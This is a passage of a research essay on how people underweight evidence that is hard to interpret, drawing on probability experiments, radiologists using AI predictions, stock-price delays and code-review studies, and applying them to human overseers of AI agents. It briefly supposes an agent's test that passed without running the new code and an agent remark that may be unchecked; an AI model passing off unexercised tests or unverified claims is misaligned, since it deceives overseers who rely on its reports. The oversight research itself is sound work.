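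A yellow draw has a probability of 3/5 if the truth ball is yellow and 2/5 if it is blue, so it multiplies the odds that the truth ball is yellow by 1.5. Two yellow draws therefore raise the probability of a yellow truth ball from 50% to 69%. Learning that one of the two was a noise ball, or drawing a blue ball next, should bring it back to 60%.

The retraction takes more thought, though, because a participant told that a draw was noise has to remember the draw's colour and work out what to believe without it. On average, retractions moved beliefs only about half as far as equivalent new draws. Someone who handled new draws perfectly but responded half as much to retractions would end up at about 65% instead of 60%.

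Participants also took longer over retractions, and their answers were less accurate and more variable. They did better when the retraction concerned the most recent draw, where they could go back to their previous answer. After a retraction, they also responded less to new draws. The effect persisted, and if anything grew, when Gonçalves and colleagues looked only at participants who seemed to understand the task well. It also appeared when participants stated their beliefs only at the end of each round, so it doesn't depend on people defending an answer they had already given.

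This seems to me the best laboratory evidence that people give less weight to evidence that takes more effort to interpret. The two kinds of news were equally strong, and people spent more time on the kind they underused, so they weren't skipping it. It is less clear whether they misunderstood the retraction or underweighted it. Everyone could read the sentence, but a participant who can't work out what it implies and cautiously changes their answer only a little ends up with the same answer as one who understands it but gives it too little weight. The extra errors and variability suggest that at least some participants struggled to work out the implication.

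Overseers also have to deal with retracted evidence. For example, a reviewer may learn from a trace that a passed test never ran the new code. The reviewer should then return to what they believed before seeing the pass, but if the laboratory result carries over, they will keep some of the confidence the test gave them.

However, it can be reasonable to keep some of the belief change that retracted evidence caused. Gonçalves and colleagues randomly chose which draws to check. If they had checked only noise balls, each retraction would have made the remaining draws more credible, and a Bayesian would not simply have returned to the earlier belief. Similarly, an auditor who searches a test suite for empty tests and reports only one gives the reviewer some reason to trust the others.

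### Saving effort or failing to notice

If people neglect difficult evidence to save effort, they should neglect it less when mistakes have worse consequences. Experimental results are mixed on whether they do.

In *Inattentive Inference*, Graeber (2023) studied evidence with more than one cause. A customer's review, for example, depends on both the product and the customer's taste, so a reader has to allow for taste when judging the product. Participants attributed too much to the cause that affected their payoff and overlooked the other. Graeber found that they hadn't noticed they needed to allow for anything else, although they were able to do so and weren't deliberately avoiding effort. Directing their attention changed the size of the error, but changing the cost of inattention did not.

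In *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities*, Morrison and Taubinsky got a different result in an online shopping experiment with sales taxes that were not obvious to shoppers. Some shoppers reacted too little to the tax and others too much, and higher stakes reduced both errors. This is consistent with people using a rough rule when little is at stake and calculating the tax when more is. Perhaps higher stakes helped because the shoppers knew there was a tax to work out, whereas Graeber's participants didn't know they were missing anything and so had no reason to try harder.

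In a pre-registered experiment, Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) varied the cost of information directly and found that people responded less to signals when the cost was higher. They also varied how much people overestimated the accuracy of their own beliefs, and greater overestimation also reduced the response. Some of the cost effect may be rational inattention, but the overconfidence is a mistake, and in their model it increases the effect of attention costs. A reviewer who is too sure that a change is good will see little point in spending an hour on its trace.

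People can also neglect something whose value they know. In an experiment by Conlon (2025), participants evaluated options with several attributes, and the experimenter set how much each attribute was worth to them. They responded much more to some attributes than to others. Telling them the value of one attribute, even when they already knew it, greatly increased the attention they gave it and distracted them from the rest. I am therefore somewhat wary of highlighting the important line in a trace that overseers neglect, because they might then pay even less attention to a second fault elsewhere.

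Average weights can hide a lot of variation between people. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use Statistics* that answers to standard probability problems cluster around several different values, and that irrelevant changes in wording shift those answers. But when Gonçalves and colleagues looked at individual participants, the weaker response to retractions seemed widespread.

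### When nobody knows what the evidence is worth

In the experiments with coins and balls, participants have all the information they need to work out how strong the evidence is, but overseers usually don't. For example, when the cattrs agent remarked that its new path would respect hooks, it may have checked this or only assumed it, and the trace gives no probabilities for either.

Epstein and Halevy (2024), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, studied behaviour that may reveal people's attitude to uncertainty about what a signal means. A Bayesian would assign a probability to each interpretation and combine them. People may instead dislike having several interpretations, and may differ in how much they dislike it. Two overseers who understand an agent's remark equally well could then treat it differently, and a researcher who saw only their decisions might wrongly conclude that one had misread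 it.

Evidence can also be easy to read and still mean little to the reader. Christopher Hsee's experiments on "evaluability", published in 1996, included two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19. People who saw only one offered $24 for the smaller dictionary and $20 for the larger. Most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can judge a torn cover. The experiment shows that an important number can lose its influence when the reader has nothing to compare it with. A reviewer who learns that an agent's run produced 17 warnings is in much the same position as someone who saw only one dictionary. The experiment can't give a weight relative to the Bayesian benchmark, because the dictionaries have no correct price.

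People can profit from making information hard to interpret. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had one participant report a secret number to another and earn more if the other guessed high. The report had to be true, but the sender could replace the number with a long string of numbers that added up to it. Senders made their reports complex more than half the time, and this earned them more because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading the evidence in front of them. Receivers may also have been naive about why a sender would complicate a report, or overconfident about their arithmetic.

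In an experiment by Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel (1996), mock jurors watched a scientific expert testify in either simple or complex language. The expert's credentials made the testimony more persuasive only when the language was complex. Researchers often cite this experiment as evidence that some people take difficulty as a sign of the author's expertise, which would give complex evidence too much influence. It supports the narrower claim that jurors judge the argument if they can follow it and otherwise rely on the expert's credentials.

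So complex evidence can persuade people who haven't weighed its content. I think this is compatible with overseers underweighting evidence that takes effort to interpret, but it changes what to look for. An overseer might treat the length of a technical trace as a simple cue that the agent was thorough, and approve the change while giving no weight to the fault the trace describes.

### Radiologists and an AI's predictions

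*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the full report of the radiologist experiment mentioned earlier, which is the most thorough attempt to estimate these weights among professionals. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and for some cases they also saw an AI's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each disease, they gave their own probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or a follow-up.

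Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. To find out how the AI changed an individual's judgement, the researchers also had 33 radiologists assess the same 60 patients four times, once with each combination of information, at least two weeks apart. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers treated the diagnoses of five specialists in chest radiology as correct. Some of those diagnoses may be wrong, but the main results held under several other ways of setting the standard.

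The AI was CheXpert, an academic system from 2019 that uses only the X-ray. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A hypothetical decision-maker who optimally combined its predictions with a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's fell by 18%, but their average accuracy didn't improve. Seeing the patient's clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

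To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated a version of the weighting formula:

$$\log(\text{odds with AI}) = b \log LR_{AI} + d \log(\text{own odds})$$

The estimated weight on the AI's prediction, $b$, was 0.26, and the weight on the radiologist's own reading, $d$, was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives a 20% chance of disease and the AI supplies independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 10. A Bayesian would raise the chance to 71%, while a radiologist with these weights would raise it to about 35%. The estimate of $b$ depends on the model, and it was 0.53 in an alternative that fitted the data less well, but radiologists gave the AI less weight than their own reading in every version.

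The AI made some judgements worse because the radiologists treated its prediction as independent of their own reading of the same image, and so double counted evidence. Underweighting alone can't explain this harm. Someone who uses their own reading correctly and moves too little towards good evidence gains less than they could, but never does worse than they would without it.

If a disease affects 10% of patients and an AI puts one patient's probability at 30%, that prediction alone is a reason for concern. But a radiologist who has already noticed a shadow and estimated 60% may have reason to be less worried if the AI examined the same shadow and estimated 30%. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas a Bayesian would have lowered them.

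In 22.5% of the assessments, treating the AI as independent would push the radiologist in the wrong direction, and seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error in these cases by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, treating the AI as independent would push the radiologist in the right direction without overshooting, and the average error fell by 0.095. In the remaining cases, where radiologists could overshoot, it rose by 0.032. Overall, these changes almost cancel out.

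To prepare, the radiologists saw 50 example cases with the AI's output, read about its accuracy and answered comprehension questions. Only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. They took about 4% longer with the AI than without it.

The AI's prediction takes a second to read but is hard to interpret, so I think reading time is a poor measure of how hard evidence is to interpret. To know what a prediction of 30% implies, a radiologist needs to know how often the disease occurs, how reliable the AI is at that level of confidence, and how much of its evidence they have already used. The screen doesn't show them the answer. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists misunderstood the AI's predictions or understood them but combined them badly, so the experiment doesn't separate misreading from underweighting.

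The radiology results are rather uncomfortable for human oversight because the best policy, given how radiologists actually behaved, would send only a few cases to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Most would go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who couldn't see it. If the radiologists had combined the information correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist who could see the prediction. The policy applies to a system that gives probabilities for a fixed list of diseases, and may not apply to generative AI.

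### What carries over to overseers

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, working on artificial problems for small amounts of money. In the retraction experiment, a participant earned either $12 or $6 in the earlier rounds, depending on one randomly chosen answer. Professionals would probably take more care over a decision that could harm a patient or break a product. However, the radiologists misjudged the AI's predictions despite being professionals doing familiar work.

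Experience may help people weigh the particular kind of evidence they have worked with. Alex Moehring suggested in an interview with Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that radiologists learn over time how far to trust their own reading of an X-ray, which would fit their near-correct weight of 0.88. In a separate experiment, the main problem was that fact-checkers overrated their own information. A senior developer might therefore be good at judging what a suspicious line of code implies but have little idea how much weight to give an agent's trace, a kind of document that hardly existed a few years ago.

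Real oversight is also harder than the laboratory tasks for a reason unrelated to participants' pay. People judging the coins knew exactly how biased each coin might be, whereas a code reviewer has to guess how often bad changes pass the tests and will rarely find out whether the guess was right. On the other hand, reviewers work with familiar material, and people sometimes reason better about familiar problems than about coloured balls. I expect the effect in the retraction experiment to have the same direction for traces, but I don't expect the figure of one half to hold.

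In the retraction experiment, too, participants saw the evidence without having to decide whether to open it. The retraction was one short sentence, yet they made only half as much use of it as they should have. An overseer with a 40-page trace also has to decide whether to open it and then find the relevant sentence.

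## What stock prices show about hard-to-read information

Investors have more to lose from neglecting evidence than people in laboratory experiments do, and some of them read tedious documents for a living. Their behaviour affects stock prices. If every investor understood a public fact and acted on it as soon as it appeared, the price would change at once, and the fact would not help predict later returns. If the fact does predict later returns, the price did not fully reflect it at first.

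In the earlier footnote example, the share price was 94 when it should have been 90. Suppose it falls to 90 over the next few months, as the cost shows up in the company's results. Someone who read the footnote and sold the stock short, by borrowing shares, selling them at 94 and buying them back at 90, earns about 4%.

Researchers look for such delays across thousands of companies. They sort shares by some public fact, buy those for which the fact is favourable and sell short those for which it is unfavourable. They then measure the *abnormal return*, the part of the return that market movements and other known influences do not explain. If a share rises 3% in a month when comparable shares rise 2%, its abnormal return is 1%, or 100 *basis points* (hundredths of a percentage point).

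### The same news for simple and complicated companies

News about an industry affects both companies that operate only in that industry and conglomerates that operate in several. *Complicated Firms* (Cohen and Lou, 2011) uses this to compare easy-to-interpret and hard-to-interpret versions of the same evidence. In its example, new research suggests that chocolate increases life expectancy. Investors can easily see what this means for a company that makes only chocolate. For a company that also makes tacos and light bulbs, they have to find out how much of the business is chocolate, and that share changes over time.

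For each conglomerate, Cohen and Lou built a matching portfolio of single-industry companies. If a conglomerate gets 40% of its sales from chocolate and 30% each from tacos and light bulbs, its portfolio holds chocolate, taco and light bulb companies in the same proportions. Suppose chocolate stocks gain 10% in a month and the other stocks don't change. The portfolio gains 4%, and so should the conglomerate's stock if nothing else happens. If the conglomerate's stock gains only 3%, the missing 1% should appear later.

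Using US data from 1977 to 2009, they ranked conglomerates each month by how well their matching portfolios had done the month before, then bought the top tenth and sold short the bottom tenth. Before trading costs, the strategy earned 118 basis points a month with all companies weighted equally and 95 with larger companies weighted more heavily. The gains did not reverse afterwards, so the conglomerates' prices seem to have been catching up with the news rather than overshooting. All the necessary information was public, including the sales of each conglomerate's main divisions, so investors only had to combine it.

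If that work causes the delay, the delay should be worse for more complicated companies, and it was. The delay was significantly weaker for conglomerates that earned most of their sales in one industry than for those with sales spread more evenly, by about half the size of the average effect. Cohen and Lou also followed companies that started in one industry and then became conglomerates. The matching portfolio's return significantly predicted how the company would do relative to its industry in the next month during the three years after the switch, but not during the three years before. A company that expands into a new industry changes in other ways too, but this comparison rules out permanent differences between companies as the explanation.

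Inattention explains the results less well. The stock prices of small single-industry companies reflected the news before those of larger conglomerates, although larger companies usually attract more attention. The delay also wasn't significantly greater for conglomerates with fewer analysts, less trading or less institutional ownership.

Another possibility is that investors understood the news but found it awkward to trade on. Someone who wants to bet on chocolate by buying the conglomerate has to make offsetting trades in taco and light bulb companies. Analysts who forecast earnings don't have this problem, yet they were late too. When they raised their forecasts for single-industry companies, they tended to raise those for the matching conglomerates a month later, and the reverse did not hold. These forecasts are the closest thing in the study to an overseer's judgement, because professionals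 state them openly and don't have to risk money on them.

The complexity that delays investors' response to real news can apparently also protect a stock's price from fads. When small investors rushed into an industry, the stock prices of its single-industry companies rose and later tended to fall back, but conglomerates' prices did neither.

### Changes in wording that few readers compare

Companies tend to reuse the text of last year's report. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) studied what happens when they change it. For example, in its 2008 report, the medical company Baxter warned of possible additional charges related to Colleague, one of its infusion pumps. In its 2009 report, filed in February 2010, it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". Its share price did not react. In late April and early May, the *New York Times*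 reported that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps and that Baxter was recalling Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20% in about two weeks.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere by comparing each annual or quarterly report from 1995 to 2014 with the one for the same period a year earlier. One of their four measures divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six words, so they score 0.83. "We expect weakness in sales" shares only two of eight words with the first sentence, so that pair scores 0.25.

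Cohen and colleagues bought the fifth of companies whose reports had changed least and sold short the fifth whose reports had changed most. With larger companies given more weight, this earned 34 to 58 basis points a month, depending on the measure of change. Trading on changes in the risk factors section earned up to 188 basis points a month, but this was the highest of many estimates, and they regard their comparison of sections as only suggestive. About 86% of changes were negative in tone. The positive ones predicted higher returns, so the meaning of the new wording mattered as well as its novelty.

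On average, prices did not react when the reports came out. The losses built up over the following six months, as news and earnings revealed the trouble. Investors may not have made the comparison. The average annual report had about 44,000 words, and investors downloaded a typical one from the regulator's website only 28 times right after its release, although some will have read it elsewhere.

The website's records also show which readers downloaded the previous year's report. When a larger share of readers did, prices reacted more strongly at filing. The changes also predicted later returns less well, although this difference was statistically significant for only two of the four measures.

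Investors also responded sooner when a company made the comparison for them. About a third of reports contained phrases such as "compared to last year", and the delay occurred mostly in the other two thirds. Financial tables already help readers compare years by printing earlier figures beside the current ones. But companies choose whether to make comparisons in their text, so those that do may also explain bad news more clearly in other ways.

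*Lazy Prices* cannot separate the difficulty of interpreting information from a failure to notice it. Finding one altered sentence in a long report takes effort, but if that sentence warns of substantial charges, it is easy to understand once found. Much of the neglect may have come from investors who read the new report without comparing it to the old one, or who read neither.

### Equally important stories in different positions

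People can be slower to use evidence only because of where it appears, even when it is no harder to read. Fedyk (2024), in *Front‐Page News*, studied stories on the Bloomberg terminal, a news and data service for finance professionals. The terminal keeps up to three stories at the top of the news screen while the others scroll past.

*Front Page News* (Fedyk 2017), an earlier version of the paper, describes how stories got those positions. Editors always pinned the most important ones. They pinned a story from the next category only if a position was free when it came out, which depended on how much other news there was. Fedyk showed headlines from this second category to 150 finance professionals without revealing their positions. The professionals picked the pinned story as more likely to move the market 48% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When they compared stories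 from the most important category with stories from the second, they picked the more important story 61% of the time, so they could recognise a difference in importance.

In the published results, front-page stories had 240% higher trading volume in the first ten minutes than equally important stories elsewhere, and 176% larger abnormal price movements. Prices fully reflected the front-page stories within an hour but took more than two days to reflect the others. In the earlier version, position also mattered more than importance. Front-page stories in the most important category moved prices 66% more in the first ten minutes than those in the second, a much smaller difference than the one due to position.

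This is the only one of the four studies with nearly random variation, but the stories varied in prominence, not in how hard they were to interpret. A similar effect could occur in code review if reviewers pay more attention to the files they see first. The delay for stories off the front page was much shorter than the month or more in *Complicated Firms*, but the two studies cover different kinds of news, companies and decades, so the difference may not come from how hard the news was to interpret.

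### Inventions that are hard to value

Hirshleifer, Hsu and Li (2018), in *Innovative Originality, Profitability, and Stock Returns*, studied information that few investors could understand quickly. They scored each patent by the number of technology classes among the earlier patents it cited, then averaged the scores of all the patents a company had received in the past five years. For example, one patent held by Affymetrix, which pioneered a method of analysing DNA, cited 30 patents from 19 classes, including semiconductors and optics.

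Companies that were more original went on to have higher, steadier and longer-lasting profits. Investors seem to have undervalued these companies, even though they could have looked up the patents. Between 1982 and 2008, buying the most original companies and selling short the least original earned abnormal returns of 20 to 35 basis points a month. There was no significant effect after the first year.

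The return was 82 to 108 basis points a month among companies that were hard to value because they were young or had opaque accounts. It was also larger where short-term institutional investors, who Hirshleifer and colleagues assume pay less attention to a company's underlying business, made up more of the shareholders. Difficulty and inattention therefore both seem to matter, but the study cannot separate their effects. Investors may not have known how original a company was, or may have known but not used the information. They may also have understood the patents but paid less for the shares because they disliked the uncertainty about what the patents would earn.

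### Other explanations for the returns

High returns might be a reward for risk. The three studies of monthly returns adjust for the usual measures of risk and still find an effect, but economists can only adjust for risks they know how to measure. Some of the other results are stronger evidence against this explanation. Analysts revise their forecasts for conglomerates late, which a reward for risk would not explain. Companies that reword their reports often face lawsuits or other trouble, so investors should if anything demand higher returns from them, yet their returns are lower. In the patent study, about a quarter of the most original companies' abnormal return came in the three days around quarterly earnings announcements, which make up only about 5% of trading days. This suggests that the profits surprised investors. Hirshleifer and colleagues still don't completely rule out risk.

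Trading costs reduce the profits but don't eliminate them. With $10 million in shares bought and $10 million in shares sold short, the strategy in *Complicated Firms* would have earned 84 to 106 basis points a month after costs. With $50 million in each, it would have earned 49 to 72, and the lower figure was not clearly different from zero. Cohen and colleagues argue that costs matter less for *Lazy Prices*, because the strategy trades rarely and the shares it sells short are relatively large and cheap to borrow. High trading costs could keep a price wrong even if everyone understood the news, but they would not explain the analysts' late forecasts.

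The profits might also be payment for the effort of reading. *Lazy Prices* starts from a model by Grossman and Stiglitz in which people earn a return for collecting and processing information. Investors who leave evidence unread could then be showing rational inattention. But 84 basis points a month on $10 million is $84,000, and Cohen and Lou's matching portfolios require little more than published sales figures, share prices and arithmetic. The effort alone hardly seems enough to explain why so few people did this work, although an investor in 1985 had slower computers and didn't know how well it would pay.

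Data mining is a more serious concern. If researchers test hundreds of facts, some will predict past returns by chance. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute over how common this is. Many published predictors fail when researchers allow for the number of tests or repeat the analysis, but Jensen and colleagues (2023) found that most replicate if the evidence is combined properly. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 118 basis points in *Complicated Firms* than for the 188 in *Lazy Prices*. The first estimate is 5.5 times its standard error, while the second is 2.8 times its standard error and the best of many estimates.

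McLean and Pontiff (2016) found that trading on predictors of stock returns earns less outside the original sample and after publication. This could mean that the original result was partly luck, or that investors read the paper and their trades removed the delay in prices. Malloy told Harvard Magazine (2019) that he expected returns to become less predictable as investors adopted tools for comparing reports. Cohen expected companies to respond by adding text to their reports and rearranging them.

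The samples in the three studies of monthly returns end between 2008 and 2014, so they cannot show which prediction came true. In related work, *From Text to Alpha* (2025) found that using language models to track changes in the disclosures of 100 large US companies improved predictions of returns, but it did not test why investors might have missed those changes.

### Whether AI tools have shortened the delay

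AI tools that read filings offer a way to test whether prices react slowly because documents are hard to interpret. The tools make a document easier to interpret without changing what it contains. If difficulty causes the delay, prices should have begun reacting faster as these tools spread, especially to documents that are hard to read.

In *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), AI summaries of company disclosures explained the market's reaction better than the full documents did. Stock prices also reflected the available information less well for companies with more padding in their disclosures.

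In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had GPT-4 judge whether news headlines were good or bad for 4,123 US stocks between October 2021 and May 2024. Prices reacted promptly to earnings reports and clinical trial results but slowly to share dealing by company insiders and to specialised conference presentations. GPT-4 outperformed the weaker GPT-3.5 most on some of the topics with slow price reactions, which suggests that this news was harder to interpret.

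The profits from trading on the AI's judgements also fell as AI use spread. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that the strategy's Sharpe ratio, which compares its average return with how much the return varies, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. They call this suggestive evidence that AI made markets more efficient. But more than half of the decline had happened by 2022, and ChatGPT only came out at the end of November that year, so something else must have caused much of it.

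A study that the University at Buffalo describes in *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* is closer to the right test, because it uses filings and compares companies. It scores each company by how much useful insight an AI can extract from its filings for a non-expert, and detailed, complex filings tend to score higher. At companies with higher scores, trading by better-informed investors fell after ChatGPT's release, as did signs of unequal information between investors. We would expect this if ordinary investors had found complex filings too much work to interpret. But a narrower gap between investors doesn't show that prices took less time to reflect the filings.

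Professional investors may have gained more at first. According to *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025), hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2 to 4 percentage points more a year than those that did not, while other kinds of funds saw no benefit. Hedge funds' use of AI made prices more efficient but initially made information more unequal. The rise in inequality is hard to reconcile with the Buffalo result unless the gains for ordinary investors came later or at different companies.

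Stock prices still seem to reflect some public information late. *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* (Lehner and Lopez-Lira, 2026) treated twelve OpenAI models from 2021 to 2025 as summaries of the public text available when each was trained. The models' views of about 7,000 US stocks predicted returns over the following month. The predictions worked better for companies with many analysts, the opposite of what one would expect if inattention caused the delay. The paper instead attributes the delay to the effort of combining information scattered across many documents, which may have remained high even as single filings became easier to read.

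By 2026, traders could profit little from short news about large companies. Dehkordi and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance and tested AI models on news from January to July 2026 about companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. For news published before the market opened, the commercial models' judgements correlated weakly with the overnight price change and almost not at all with the change after opening. None of the study's registered trading strategies made reliable profits after costs. However, large companies' share prices already reacted quickly to news decades ago, so the result does not show that AI made them react faster.

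There is still no direct test of whether price delays, either for conglomerates or after changes in the wording of reports, shrank more for complicated companies once AI tools became common. If companies respond with longer and more convoluted reports, as Cohen predicted, they could cancel out some of the effort AI saves. A persistent delay would then not prove that the difficulty of interpretation was unimportant.

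### From prices to one person's judgement

The models of limited attention showed that a price can respond too little either because some investors miss the evidence or because all of them underweight it. The four studies therefore show that markets use some public evidence late, but not how much weight any one investor gives it. Even the analysts' forecasts in *Complicated Firms* are averages across analysts, and nobody recorded which documents they had read.

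Markets also correct neglect in a way that oversight usually does not. An investor who reads the footnote can profit from others' failure to read it, and everyone else eventually learns from the company's results. When a reviewer approves a change despite a fault in its trace, other people rarely have a similar reason to go back and read the trace, so the fault can stay in the program until it causes visible damage.

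## Experiments on code review

In code review experiments, researchers can plant faults themselves, so they know which ones each reviewer missed. They may never learn of a fault that a reviewer approves at work. The changes in these experiments are small and people wrote nearly all of the code, but the task is similar to the cattrs developer's.

### Defects that look wrong and defects that don't

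A review tool such as GitHub lists the changed files, usually in alphabetical order, and marks the lines the author added or removed. Reviewers also see the author's description, the test results and one another's comments. They can comment on any line, then approve the change or ask for corrections.

Reviewers can spot some defects without knowing what the code is for. In Java, a "switch" statement lists the code to run in each of several cases, and each case normally ends with "break". Without it, the program continues into the next case. A reviewer who habitually checks for "break" can notice that it is missing.

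Reviewers can spot other defects only after working out what the code should do. Suppose the documentation offers a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code gives it only to levels above 2 and below 5, so customers at level 2 get nothing. To notice the error, a reviewer has to read the documentation and try the boundary value, which programmers call a corner case. Race conditions, which cause trouble only when parts of a program happen to run in a particular order, are harder to find. A developer quoted in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said of them, "In three minutes, you're never going to find that."

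Interpretation cost also depends on the reader. Someone who has never come across a missing "break" has to reason it out too.

### File order

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, studied whether a file's position affects how well people review it. They began with 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, of which 26,685 had at least one review comment from a person. Later files received fewer comments. The correlation was weak (−0.20), but it remained after they controlled for the size of the change to each file, the number of commenters and whether the file contained tests. Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, also found a weak correlation.

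Comments are a poor measure of how well someone has reviewed a file, though. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) finds that files near the top get more comments but are also disproportionately linked to bugs that surface later. Reviewers may comment on a file because it is difficult, or because they dislike its style, and still miss the bug. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) finds that putting the files with the largest changes first is better than alphabetical order at bringing the files that attract comments to the top, but that need not help reviewers find more defects.

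Fregnan and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment. Their 106 participants, 72 of them software developers, reviewed an invented Java change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. One file contained the discount defect described above, and another was missing a "break". The discount file came first and the "break" file last for 56 participants, and the two were swapped for the other 50. None of the participants knew in advance that the change had planted defects.

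| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case (discount) | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the corner case were 64% lower when its file came last. The difference for the missing "break" was smaller and not statistically significant. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Almost three quarters said the file's position had not affected whether they found the corner case, but each had seen the files in only one order.

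Fregnan and colleagues suggest that order mattered more for the corner case because it takes more mental effort to find. One participant who missed it admitted not reading the documentation carefully enough and said "there was not anything obviously wrong with the code". One who found the missing "break" was used to checking every switch statement. If attention declines during a review, a habit like that should last longer than careful comparison of the code with the documentation. Overall, 52 participants found the corner case and 50 found the missing "break", so the corner case wasn't simply harder to find. An earlier experiment, summarised in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), gives some support to the explanation based on mental effort, since reviewers with more working memory were better at finding defects spread across the code.

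But the experiment can't establish this with only two defects. An effect that is significant for one defect and not for the other may still be the same size for both. Based on the published counts, the two effects differ by only about 1.1 standard errors, which would often happen by chance. The defects also differ in ways other than the reasoning they require. For instance, they are in different files, and lists of common Java mistakes warn about the missing "break". A proper test would need many defects of each kind.

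Even if the suggestion is right, it concerns reviewers' attention more than the weight they give evidence. The corner case takes the same work to find wherever its file appears, but the amount of work the reviewers were able or willing to do changed.

### Knowing what to look for

An earlier reviewer's comment might lead the next reviewer to look for the same kind of bug and overlook others. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested this with 85 developers. Each reviewed one of two code changes containing three planted bugs, two of them of the same type. About half saw a comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type.

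In the first change, either bug would crash the program if it received "null", Java's marker for a missing value. Reviewers rarely check for this, because they expect the code that supplies the value to have checked already. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the second bug, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see the comment. In the second change, both bugs were corner cases, which reviewers look for anyway. The comment made no significant difference there (10 of 22 developers found the second bug with it and 8 of 25 without it).

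The comments also did not significantly reduce how often reviewers found the remaining bug. In the first change, however, 14 of 17 reviewers found it without the comment and 14 of 21 found it with the comment, and these groups are too small to rule out a real reduction. Conlon's laboratory experiment, in which drawing attention to one attribute distracted people from the others, is a reason not to dismiss that possibility.

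Some developers who missed a corner case in the first change said they had assumed that the tests covered it. They had relied on a simple cue instead of reasoning about the case.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 participants a 160-line Java change that registered new users of a website and had two security flaws. One was a single line that chose MD5, an old method of scrambling passwords that attackers can break. The other was an error message that copied a user's details into a log file. One group received no special instructions, and the other three were told to focus on security. Of those three, one also had to work through a general checklist with 22 items, and another through a version with the seven items relevant to this change.

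| Instructions | Found the MD5 flaw | Found the log leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 33 (21%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Focus on security | 25 of 41 (61%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Same, with general checklist | 20 of 35 (57%) | 16 of 35 (46%) |
| Same, with tailored checklist | 28 of 41 (68%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |

The MD5 result shows that reviewers can miss a defect that is easy to interpret. The flaw is a three-character name on one line, and anyone who knows that MD5 is unsafe can recognise it in a second. Asking reviewers to focus on security nearly tripled the share who reported the flaw, even though the instruction didn't make the line easier to read or tell them anything about MD5. Many of the reviewers who weren't given the instruction must therefore have been able to find the flaw, but either weren't looking for that kind of fault or didn't think it was their job to report it. Three of them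 said that it wasn't their responsibility. A researcher who saw only that 79% had missed the flaw might have wrongly concluded that it was hard to interpret.

The instruction may have worked partly by changing what participants believed. Reviewers asked for a security review can reasonably suspect a security problem, and a Bayesian with that suspicion would search harder. Reviewers also learn from the request what the person asking cares about. So the improvement does not show that the first group was careless, given what it believed and what it thought mattered.

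Neither checklist made a significant difference beyond the instruction, even though both had items on the two flaws. An item about weak cryptography doesn't help much if the reader doesn't know which methods are weak. One participant with a checklist considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice, so they read the evidence but misinterpreted it. Others ignored the checklist or used it only after finishing.

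### Starting from an AI's review

An AI review also points people to places in the code to check, but it can list dozens and leave out the one that matters. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compared 72 reviews by 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals. The researchers planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs. Most of the issues, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it do the wrong thing. The developers started a third of the reviews with no earlier review to work from, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a complete list of the planted issues, which the researchers had written and presented as an AI's work.

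The GPT-4 reviews named 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from these reviews named a median of 50% in their final reviews, the same as developers who worked unaided. If the aided developers had searched as usual and added GPT-4's findings, they would have reached roughly 70%, assuming the two sets of findings overlapped only by chance, or less if people and GPT-4 tend to notice the same issues. But they evidently added little of their own. They kept 89% of GPT-4's points and mostly focused on the lines it had flagged. Together, their reviews covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews.

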